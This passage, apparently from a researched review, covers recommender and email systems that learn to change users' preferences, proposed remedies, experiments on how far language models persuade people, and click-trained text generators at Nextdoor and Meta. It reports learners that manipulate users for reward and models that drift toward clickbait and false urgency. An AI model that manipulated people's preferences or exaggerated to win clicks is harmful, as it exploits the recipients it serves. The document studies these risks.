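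The learner gained surprisingly little by tampering with users. A simple policy that chose ten articles at random and then stuck to the source with the best click rate collected similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept arriving at the tampering policy anyway. The comparison also suggests that an operator who knew about the problem could sometimes avoid it and lose little reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans had chosen a version of Q-learning that is guaranteed to reach the best policy eventually, and had created simulated users on whom tampering would work. Their result therefore shows that a learner can find such a strategy where one exists, but not how often tampering would work on real people. Tests of language models that write their own messages came later.

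### Short-sighted systems and hidden incentives

Many mailing systems, including the software in the fitness trial, consider only the next response. Such a system would choose better writing in the example, because it never credits the alarming email with later clicks. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) investigated how reliable this protection is.

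Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in the data it receives. A mailing system can cause it by changing what recipients want, as the alarming email does, or by changing who the recipients are. If the target were the click rate rather than the number of clicks, the system could raise the rate from 3.8 to 5.6 per cent by annoying 5,000 uninterested people into unsubscribing.

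Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "revealed" if the system, given enough training, would learn the rewarded behaviour more often than by chance, and "hidden" if it would not. The short-sighted mailing system has a hidden incentive to send the alarm. The danger is that someone changes the training method for ordinary reasons, without changing the target metric, and reveals an incentive nobody knew about.

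Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests to find out which methods do this. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so it should predict zero for both. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. A learner fails the test if it accepts a larger error now to get an easier task later.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. Always cooperating therefore averages 0 points a round, and always defecting averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current round's reward, so it should defect. Cooperation corresponds to the alarming email, because the learner gives up reward now for better conditions later.

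Ordinary learning methods almost always passed both tests. Learners often failed after Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals between replacements. Each copy was still trained only for immediate reward, but the selection between copies favoured those that had given up reward earlier and gained more later as a result.

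The incentive sometimes emerged even when selection happened after every round, too soon for a sacrifice to bring any benefit. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation coincides with good conditions and selection favours it. Short-sighted Q-learning can learn the same correlation. It failed in 10 of 30 runs, but only from specially chosen starting conditions. Otherwise it always learned to defect.

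A company could easily build something similar to population-based training without meaning to. It might run five short-sighted programs on separate mailing lists and, every quarter, replace the weakest with a copy of the one that got the most clicks. If one program sends the alarming email by chance in the first of twelve weeks, it finishes with 6,262 clicks against 4,800 for better writing, and the company copies it. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues similarly suggest that routine retraining and tuning may push systems towards long-term manipulation, even if each system optimises a short-term metric.

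Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of its environment after every step. In the example, the company would rotate its five programs among the five lists, so the benefit of the alarm would go to whichever program took over the list rather than the one that sent it. In the simple tests, this reduced failures almost to the level seen with ordinary learning, except in some runs with small populations and very frequent selection.

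Context swapping did not help in Krueger and colleagues' more realistic simulation, a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. By design, the simulated users grew more interested in any topic the recommender showed them and came back more often if they liked the articles. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable there because the copies of the simulation drift apart, so what a learner picks up in one may be wrong in the next. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the simulation and found that swapping slowed the change in interests at first but led to more change by the end, because the recommender became more accurate.

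### Estimating the change and penalising it

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to predict how a system will change people's preferences before it is deployed. The researchers start with records of what earlier systems showed people and what they chose. They train a model to predict each person's next choice by first estimating that person's preferences, then applying a fixed rule for how preferences lead to choices. To test a new system, they simulate it showing someone an item, use the model to predict their choice, add the result to their history and repeat. This estimates what the person would want after using the new system for a long time.

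They then need to decide whether the change is acceptable. Since nobody can list all the good changes, Carroll and colleagues define a few "safe" ones and treat large departures from them as suspect. One safe case is that the person keeps her initial preferences. Another is that her preferences change as they would have if the recommender had picked items at random, which Carroll and colleagues call a natural shift. During training, the system tries to maximise

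value now + a × (value under initial preferences) + b × (value under natural preferences),

where each term judges the items the person chose by a different set of preferences, and a and b are weights that the designers pick.

The formula's result depends heavily on its weights, a and b. In the mailing example, with expected clicks as the value and no natural change in anyone's interests, each send after the alarm is worth 542 by current preferences but only 380 by the original ones. With a and b both at 1, better writing now wins over two or three sends, but the alarm still wins over four or more. The alarm would lose over any number of sends only if a and b added up to more than 7.

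Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users and set all the weights equal. The table compares three of their systems, each trained and evaluated with full knowledge of how the users worked.

| System | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
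| Long-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-sighted system without a penalty got the most engagement, but users would have valued the same items at about zero under their original preferences. The short-sighted system also pushed users away from their initial preferences, though less strongly. The penalty prevented most of this shift, but it reduced engagement by about 30 per cent compared with the unpenalised long-sighted system. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few operators would accept it voluntarily.

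In practice, a designer would have to rely on the estimated model of users. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalised system still scored higher, but the unpenalised system's combined score was estimated at 7.17 when its true score was 3.36. A designer would therefore have ranked the two systems correctly but underestimated how much the worse one changed people.

The method also needs records that cover enough different situations, and a roughly correct rule linking preferences to choices. It still predicted well when Carroll and colleagues used a somewhat wrong rule, but their simulated users were much simpler than people, and the simulation was deliberately designed so that a long-sighted system would shift preferences. Email adds a difficulty, because a recipient who does not click may dislike the offer or may never have seen it. However, an operator does not have to imagine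 natural shifts, because it could send randomly chosen emails to a holdout group and watch how that group's clicks change.

### Giving no credit for the change

Farquhar and colleagues propose removing the reward for changing people. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, delicate if designers can't easily specify what they want it to be like and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. Their path-specific objective gives the system credit for the effects of an action except those that pass through the delicate part. They calculate this credit as the reward the action would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action.

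Their simplest illustration is a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path brings a reward of 1 and the short path brings 10, but a person is standing on the short one. An ordinary learner pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, the robot calculates the value of the short path as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path.

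In the mailing example, the delicate part is recipients' interest in the subject. The software would score every later send as if only 1,000 people were interested. The alarming email would score 300 clicks on the first send and 380 on each later one, so better writing would score higher however many sends were counted. Unlike the penalty, this method needs no weights. The software could still benefit from an accident, however. If it sent the alarming email while experimenting, it would then exploit the 900 people's new interest, just as the robot takes the short path if the person happens to fall into the river.

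To use the objective, designers need to estimate how interests would have developed under the default. They can simulate a trustworthy alternative system, assume a rule for how interests usually change, or assume that interests stay as they were at the start. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three methods in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. Each reduced the change in users' interests without meaningfully harming accuracy. Assuming fixed interests is the easiest method, but Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that it serves people badly when their interests change for reasons of their own. Someone who takes up politics would keep getting few political articles, because the system would still rely on her earlier interests.

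The other assumptions are harder to meet. The designer needs a correct diagram of what causes what, some way to observe recipients' interests, and an ethical decision about which parts of a person are delicate. Experiments alone cannot identify path-specific effects, except within a single step, so the designer has to calculate them in a simulation or rely on further assumptions. An operator therefore couldn't find these effects just by running a larger split test.

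The delicate part must also be stable, meaning that a system with no incentive to change it is unlikely to do harm by accident. The simulated news readers did not meet this condition. They grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them more. Likewise, if an alarming email got 450 clicks straight away, a system with a path-specific objective would send it for those clicks alone, as a short-sighted system would, and the email would still change 900 people.

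### Which changes are legitimate?

Both safeguards rely on someone deciding which changes in people a system may cause. Forbidding all such changes would make many useful systems pointless. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm, which changes how drivers behave and so makes its own crash predictions false. Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper describes software that chooses the order of maths exercises and is useful only because it changes what students believe. An exercise company that helps a lapsed member enjoy exercise has also changed her preferences, and she may be grateful.

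Carroll, Foote and colleagues later showed, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), why mathematics alone doesn't settle whether changing someone's preferences is acceptable. In their example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates this at first, which loses the system 100 points, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, each further exposure gains it 100. Like the alarming email, the exposure raises the system's total score if the series is long enough. Bob would have objected to the policy beforehand but approves of it afterwards. If the change were a welcome one, the equations could be exactly the same, yet most people would reach the opposite verdict.

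Always giving priority to a person's original preferences fails too. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system would have to keep him one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which preferences count, and each either permitted influence that seems wrong or was so cautious that in many situations the system could do nothing.

Operators can avoid some of this by asking people. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. A mailing system could ask its recipients similar questions. The answers wouldn't settle every case, since someone who has been manipulated may approve of the result. An operator paid by the click also has little reason to ask people who might want to click less.

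## How far automated messages move people, from field trials to language models

The alarming email in the mailing example was worth sending only if it persuaded enough readers. Randomised trials on real people better show how far messages move them. One of the largest collections of these trials comes from governments, which mostly tested messages such as official letters and emails.

### Nudges in journals and in government

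DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared nudge trials from academic journals with trials by two American nudge units, teams that apply behavioural science to public services. The Office of Evaluation Sciences works with federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team worked mainly with cities. The units typically simplified a letter or email, added a reminder or mentioned what other people do, and counted how many recipients took a step such as rejoining a savings plan. The averages in the table come from the working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), and the published averages are almost identical.

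| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | 505,337 | Over 23 million |
| Median group that got a nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Acted without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average gain from the nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Gain relative to the starting rate | 33.5% | 8.1% |

The nudges in journals look about six times as effective. Much of that gap comes from publication bias: researchers mainly write up, and journals mainly accept, trials that found an effect. The median journal trial has only 484 people in a group, too few to reliably detect a small effect. Going by DellaVigna and Linos's figures for statistical power, a gain in such a trial has to reach about 4.4 percentage points to count as significant. If the true gain is 1.4 points, only about one trial in eleven will reach that threshold by chance, and each of those will overstate the effect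 at least threefold. If researchers publish only those trials, the published average will be far too high.

The nudge units recorded every trial regardless of result, so publication bias doesn't affect their average. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that an academic trial without a significant result had roughly a one in ten chance of being published. The journal trials with enough participants showed gains of around 1 point, much like the government trials. In 2020 DellaVigna and Linos thought publication bias could explain the whole gap, but in the published version they put its share at about 70 per cent and attributed most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves. Academics more often met people in person or rearranged their options, while the units mostly wrote to people. The units could also seldom change a default option, although changing a default tends to have a larger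 effect than rewording a letter.

A gain of 1.4 points is worth having, because it means 14,000 more people act for every million who get the letter, and rewording a letter costs almost nothing. But the gain probably depends on the starting rate. If only 2 per cent of a shop's lapsed customers would come back anyway, an 8 per cent improvement adds 0.16 points, or 1,600 people in a million. When DellaVigna and Linos asked forecasters to predict the nudge units' average gain, most guessed too high. The median guess was 4 points, although people who ran nudges for a living guessed 1.95.

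### What makes a language model persuasive

*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis of 121 experiments, which found no overall difference between people and early AI communicators in their effect on attitudes or behaviour. Large language models then made it easy to write a new argument for any reader. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) showed in three experiments with 4,829 participants that messages from a model could shift readers' attitudes even on polarised policies, such as a ban on assault weapons.

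Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, investigated which features make a model persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement twice, on a scale from 0 to 100. Between the ratings, most of them chatted with one of 19 models that was trying to persuade them, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, a chat moved opinion 9.4 points further than the control. The table shows how much difference various features made.

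| Change | Extra movement in opinion |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a single 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| A later version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained differently | 3.5 points |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open models only) | 2.3 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 points |
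| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 points |

Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than the single message. Based on those figures, the single message, which is the condition most like an email, moved opinion by about 7 points.

The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But instructions to emphasise information also made the models less accurate. The later GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 per cent of the time under those instructions and 78 per cent of the time otherwise. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Rewarding software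 for persuasion may therefore not encourage falsehoods in particular, but it doesn't encourage accuracy either.

### Against adverts, debaters and canvassers

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested language models during national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants rated the candidates, then chatted with a model that advocated for one of the two leading ones. There were 2,306 American participants, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, and about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, according to Scientific American. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Donald Trump's supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after talking to a model that favoured her, and that Harris's supporters moved less towards Trump. The average shift in Canada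 and Poland was about ten points, perhaps because voters there had less settled views of the candidates.

Lin and colleagues describe these effects as larger than researchers usually find for video adverts. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested chatbots and videos in the same experiments and found no such advantage. In one, a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants did as well as a chatbot. In another, real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds did as well as the chatbot on one measure and slightly better on another. These direct comparisons are better evidence than a comparison with earlier research, but Chen and colleagues told their chatbot to listen and build rapport, as door-to-door canvassers are trained to do. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments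 found a canvassing style less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive, so a chatbot that argued from facts might have beaten the adverts.

The most demanding comparison so far is between language models and people who persuade professionally or in competitions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants then chatted by text with either a human or a model, without being told which. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

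| Human persuaders | Movement in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but this didn't significantly improve their results. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

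The models' advantage came largely from how much they could write. They averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the models' factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

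It isn't clear why quantity works. The claims may add up, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader. Readers may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would make quantity a peripheral cue like the ones on Cialdini's list.

### Getting people to act

The results for language models so far concern people's stated opinions, but the operator of a mailing system usually wants people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, a chat of about seven minutes with a persuasive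 model raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between how much the chats changed opinions and how much they increased signing. In the second experiment, instructions to give facts about the issue were the most effective of eight strategies for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the strategies, which included emotional appeals and securing small commitments before larger ones, raised signing by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

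An AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. In the last of the 2026 experiments against human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted with one of them or with Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of about 15 pence is much more certain. Participants were also giving away part of a bonus they had just received, which is easier than setting up a monthly payment.

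A language model can change which product shoppers choose without making them want it more. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a book to keep. The researchers had secretly and randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent chose one, which is close to chance. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent did, and when the chatbot was instructed to persuade, 61.2 per cent did. Participants could then swap their book for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. This kind of persuasion is therefore much more useful to a publisher that pays for placement than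 to a shop that only wants people to value its books more, for which it may have no effect.

### Does tailoring the message help?

A persuasion profile is useful only if people respond differently to the same message. Researchers have disputed whether they do, as Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) note in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. The clearest evidence for tailoring by language models comes from Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. They had GPT-3 write pairs of iPhone adverts for people with opposite personalities, such as "extraverted and enthusiastic" and "reserved and quiet". In the first study, 120 people rated on a scale which advert in each pair they found more effective, then filled in a personality questionnaire.

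People tended to prefer the advert that matched them. Someone one standard deviation more extraverted than average leaned towards the extravert's advert by 0.40 standard deviations. Matching also worked for openness (0.36) and conscientiousness (0.29), but not for agreeableness. When Matz and colleagues repeated the study with 471 people, the three effects shrank to between 0.16 and 0.29, and matching on agreeableness again made no difference.

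Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller effect from personalization in 2025. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included age, gender and politics. On average, these methods moved opinions an extra 0.43 points, and none added more than one point in any experiment.

Both findings can be right because the two studies made different comparisons. Matz and colleagues compared an advert that suited the reader with one written for the opposite kind of person. A quiet reader may have preferred the quiet advert partly because she disliked the loud one. An operator who doesn't tailor would send her something neutral, so the gain from tailoring would probably be smaller than the gap between the two adverts. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a tailored persuader with an untailored one, which is the comparison that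 matters to that operator.

They also measured different things. In their first studies, Matz and colleagues asked people which advert seemed more effective, but Chen and colleagues point out that such judgements rarely correlate with a message's real effect. For example, the fitness trial's authority messages scored highest in the pretest but did no better than the plain reminder in use. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that people rated political adverts as more persuasive when these matched their openness to experience, so their result has the same weakness.

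A profile of the recipient might help an email more than a chatbot, because a chatbot without a profile can still adapt to the person by reading and answering their objections, which an email can't do. The evidence from political messages doesn't support this so far. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. An earlier study by Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring political messages to demographics. But in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts explain that they tested one model with one kind of instruction and expect other experiments to find an advantage.

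None of these studies tested a behavioural profile like the one in the fitness trial. Even a small gain could matter to an operator who can tailor messages to a million people for free. But tailoring on personality or demographics matters much less than whether a person reads the message at all.

### Attention, decay and competition

Sceptics mostly accept that language models can persuade attentive readers, but object that few recipients will read attentively. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and a paid experiment guarantees the first. If a message moves its readers by 7 points but only one recipient in five reads it, the average movement over the whole list is 1.4 points. A large effect in an experiment is therefore compatible with a small one across a mailing list. The 1.4-point figure matches the nudge units' average only by coincidence,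 since that average measures actions rather than opinions.

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of finding willing people, compared with $100 by ordinary campaigning. They still judged ordinary campaigning more useful because it is far easier to scale up. Participants in the 2025 experiments had earned their fee after two turns of conversation but stayed for seven on average, so the fee alone did not keep them talking. However, they had already agreed to take part in a survey. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the results might not carry over to real political environments.

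The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues' chatbot kept 57 per cent of its effect over five weeks, about the same as the video. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had argued with debaters, canvassers and AI models, most of them about ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had been asked to give to Save the Children got another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI's chat nor the canvassers' had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

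The decay of a message's effect is a serious problem for anyone trying to win an election next year. It matters less to a charity or shop that receives a donation or makes a sale before the effect fades. A sender can also write again, although nobody has established whether repeated conversations with an AI sustain the effect.

Experiments usually leave out competition. Participants heard from one persuader at a time, whereas a real inbox also contains emails from rival charities, opposing parties and many shops. If both sides use equally good models, much of the effect could cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how well they persuade each one. An operator may therefore gain more by reaching twice as many people than by writing a better message.

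The nudge units' trials are the best answer to the sceptics because they took place in ordinary life. Their letters and emails competed with everything else people received. The average effect was small but clearly above zero, even though it includes people who threw the letter away.

### What carries over to email

None of these language-model experiments sent its persuasive messages by email. The AI's lead over human experts is the result least likely to apply to email, because it depended on writing quickly during a live conversation. A copywriter who has a day to write one email can include as many facts as a model can. Huang and Wang's meta-analysis found that early AI systems influenced behaviour more than humans did in one-way communication, but it covers many kinds of message. The model's main advantage in email is probably that it can write a different text for every recipient at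 almost no cost. If recipients can reply and the software answers, the exchange becomes a conversation and the evidence from chat applies more directly.

The experiments on petitions and donations are more relevant to automated email than those on opinions, because the software is nearly always set up to increase some action. People on a mailing list have usually bought something, joined or donated before, so they resemble the sympathisers who provided most of the extra signatures. This suggests that email will be better at getting willing people to act than at changing anyone's mind. It also suggests that software which learns from clicks will not necessarily write the fact-filled messages that change opinions.

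The results of the book experiment apply only partly to email. Putting the sponsored books first had little effect, so an email that only lists a favoured product first may do little. An email that argues for the product might do better, but the chatbot that steered so many readers had the advantage of being able to ask them first what they liked.

The nudge units' 1.4-point effect is a better guide to the effect of a single email to a whole list than any result from chat experiments with paid participants, though it may well be too high for purchases. Operators will accept much smaller gains. LinkedIn adopted its notification software for a rise in visits too small for most of these experiments to detect. A system that compares millions of responses can find gains of that size and keep adding to them.

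## Training the writer on recipients' reactions, 2023 to 2026

Few of the language models in those experiments had been trained on the reactions of the people they were meant to persuade. An operator with a mailing list can train a model this way, because each mailing shows which texts recipients click on. Earlier software used clicks mainly to choose among messages that people had written. Since 2023, companies have also used clicks to train language models that choose or write the text, and researchers have used simulated audiences to find out what else a model might learn from such training.

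### Choosing the better subject line

An operator can use recipients' reactions without changing the writer. A language model writes several versions of a text, a second model, called a reward model, predicts how well recipients will respond to each, and the system sends the version with the best predicted response. Engineers call this best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of versions.

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, has used this method for email. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes emails that each contained one post from a neighbour. The subject line had always been the first few words of the post, and Nextdoor hoped ChatGPT could write a better one. One post began, "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get", and ChatGPT suggested "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" ChatGPT's line is more informative, but its click rate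 was 56 per cent of the original's. Zeng and colleagues thought ChatGPT's line looked like a marketing phrase. The original also breaks off before it reveals what the petition is for, so perhaps people clicked to find out.

To get training data, Nextdoor emailed the same posts to some users with the original subject line and to others with ChatGPT's. It counted ChatGPT's line as the winner if its click rate was more than 10 per cent higher, and as the loser if it was more than 10 per cent lower. It discarded closer results and any post with fewer than 300 emails. ChatGPT's line won in 40 per cent of the roughly 50,000 remaining examples. The engineers then fine-tuned a small version of GPT-3 (continued its training) on these examples. It learned to answer "yes" or "no" when given a post and a subject line, and the probability of "yes" became the line's score.

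The resulting reward model picked the winning line 66.85 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 without this training did so 42.5 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A larger fine-tuned model did no better than the small one. Some of the remaining errors probably came from the data, because many lines must have won or lost by chance. If 5 per cent of people click, for example, 300 emails produce about 15 clicks, and chance alone will often raise or lower that number by four.

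Even so, the reward model was accurate enough to be useful. The table shows how sessions (visits to Nextdoor) changed compared with always using the first words of the post.

| How Nextdoor chose the subject line | Change in sessions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT extracted it from the post | −2.8% |
| ChatGPT extracted it, and the reward model chose between that and the first words | +1% |

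The last method also raised weekly users by 0.4 per cent and advertising revenue by 1 per cent. The reward model accounts for the improvement from −2.8 to +1 per cent, and better instructions to ChatGPT account for the rest. The reward model helped mostly by rejecting ChatGPT's lines. It identified only 37 per cent of the cases in which ChatGPT's line was better, but when it chose ChatGPT's line, users agreed 67 per cent of the time.

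In its successful examples, the reward model chose "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car" over "Good morning neighbors", and a line about a firework setting fire to a condo over "Friends of ours!" The chosen lines are more informative about the post and also more dramatic, and clicks don't show which quality people responded to. Zeng and colleagues describe the reward model as a second guardrail against misleading lines that look like clickbait, but it can only work as one if people click on such lines less often. The instruction to extract text without editing it is better protection because it leaves ChatGPT little room to invent anything, though ChatGPT can still pick the most alarming phrase in a post.

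Choosing the best of five ChatGPT versions, instead of generating only one, raised the reward model's average score by 42 per cent, but a live test found no promising further gain in engagement. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to noise in the test. Another possible explanation is that a system choosing from more versions will more often pick one that the reward model has overrated.

### Training the writer itself

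Best-of-N sampling only selects from texts the writer already produces. An operator can change the writer's output by fine-tuning it on texts that won earlier split tests. Nextdoor tried this too. Its reward model scored 84 per cent of the new writer's lines at least as high as the originals, but most of those lines were identical to the originals. In most of the training examples, the first words of the post had won, so the writer had learned to copy them. Nextdoor did not deploy the fine-tuned writer.

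Angelopoulos and colleagues had more success when they fine-tuned models on split tests of email subject lines. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) reports that the new lines got a higher click rate than lines written by people. The paper also warns that records of past sends can mislead a model when there are no randomised tests. If a shop uses the word "gift" mostly in December, when people buy more anyway, a model trained on its records may wrongly learn that the word increases sales.

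Even when its training data come from randomised tests, a model can learn to exaggerate. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that ordinary fine-tuning on split tests of headlines raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7 to 43.7 per cent, made the language more hyperbolic and narrowed the vocabulary. The data came from 32,487 headline tests by the website Upworthy, according to *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026), a talk on what appears to be the same project. The proposed remedy is to give the model tested explanations of why a headline works, such as curiosity, along with the results.

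A device can spread this way even if it has only a small advantage. Suppose a writer puts a false deadline in 1 per cent of its emails, and an email with a deadline beats one without it 60 per cent of the time. The operator generates emails in pairs, keeps the winner of each pair and trains the writer to match the winners. If a share q of emails contain a deadline before a round of training, the share afterwards is

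q² + 2q(1 − q) × 0.6.

The first term covers pairs in which both emails have a deadline, and the second covers pairs in which only one does. The share is 1.2 per cent after one round, 6 per cent after ten and 29 per cent after twenty, even if nobody at the company chooses or notices the deadline.

In reinforcement learning, the writer produces a text, the reward model scores it at once, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely, so there is no wait for a new split test in each round. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used this method for adverts. An advertiser types some text, and the software suggests variations that the advertiser can use, edit or ignore.

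Meta already had suitable data, because advertisers often run one advert with several texts while keeping the image, title and audience the same. From each set of texts, the engineers made pairs and marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred. They trained the reward model to give each text a score r, so that the probability of text A beating text B is

exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

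A text that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73 per cent of the time. The engineers had also tried predicting each text's click rate directly, but that method ranked similar texts less accurately.

They then trained the writer, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to maximise

reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) − α × length.

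The weights β and α set the size of the penalties. Without the drift penalty, the writer could move towards strange texts that the reward model overrates. The length penalty counters the writer's tendency to produce overlong adverts.

Meta tested the new writer, AdLlama, for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers. About half got AdLlama, and the rest got a model that imitated adverts written by contractors and by a larger language model. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7 per cent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent of views. The result is statistically significant (p = .03), but going by the reported standard error, the true gain could range from under 1 per cent to about 13 per cent.

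Advertisers with AdLlama also created more variations, averaging 19.9 each instead of 16.8. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so some of the gain may have come from having a larger selection. The study compared two AI writers, so it doesn't show that AdLlama beats a human copywriter. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which were too rare to train on. Their main results include no measure of the adverts' accuracy. The advertiser had to approve each text, so a person could reject a false claim, but the subject-line system at Nextdoor had no such step.

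### A chatbot that learned to say goodbye

Meta has also trained its chatbot on users' reactions. The results come from chat rather than email, but they show what can go wrong when a fairly large model is trained on real people's reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji. They then trained 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on a mix of scores for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. In a split test, each version answered at least a million user messages.

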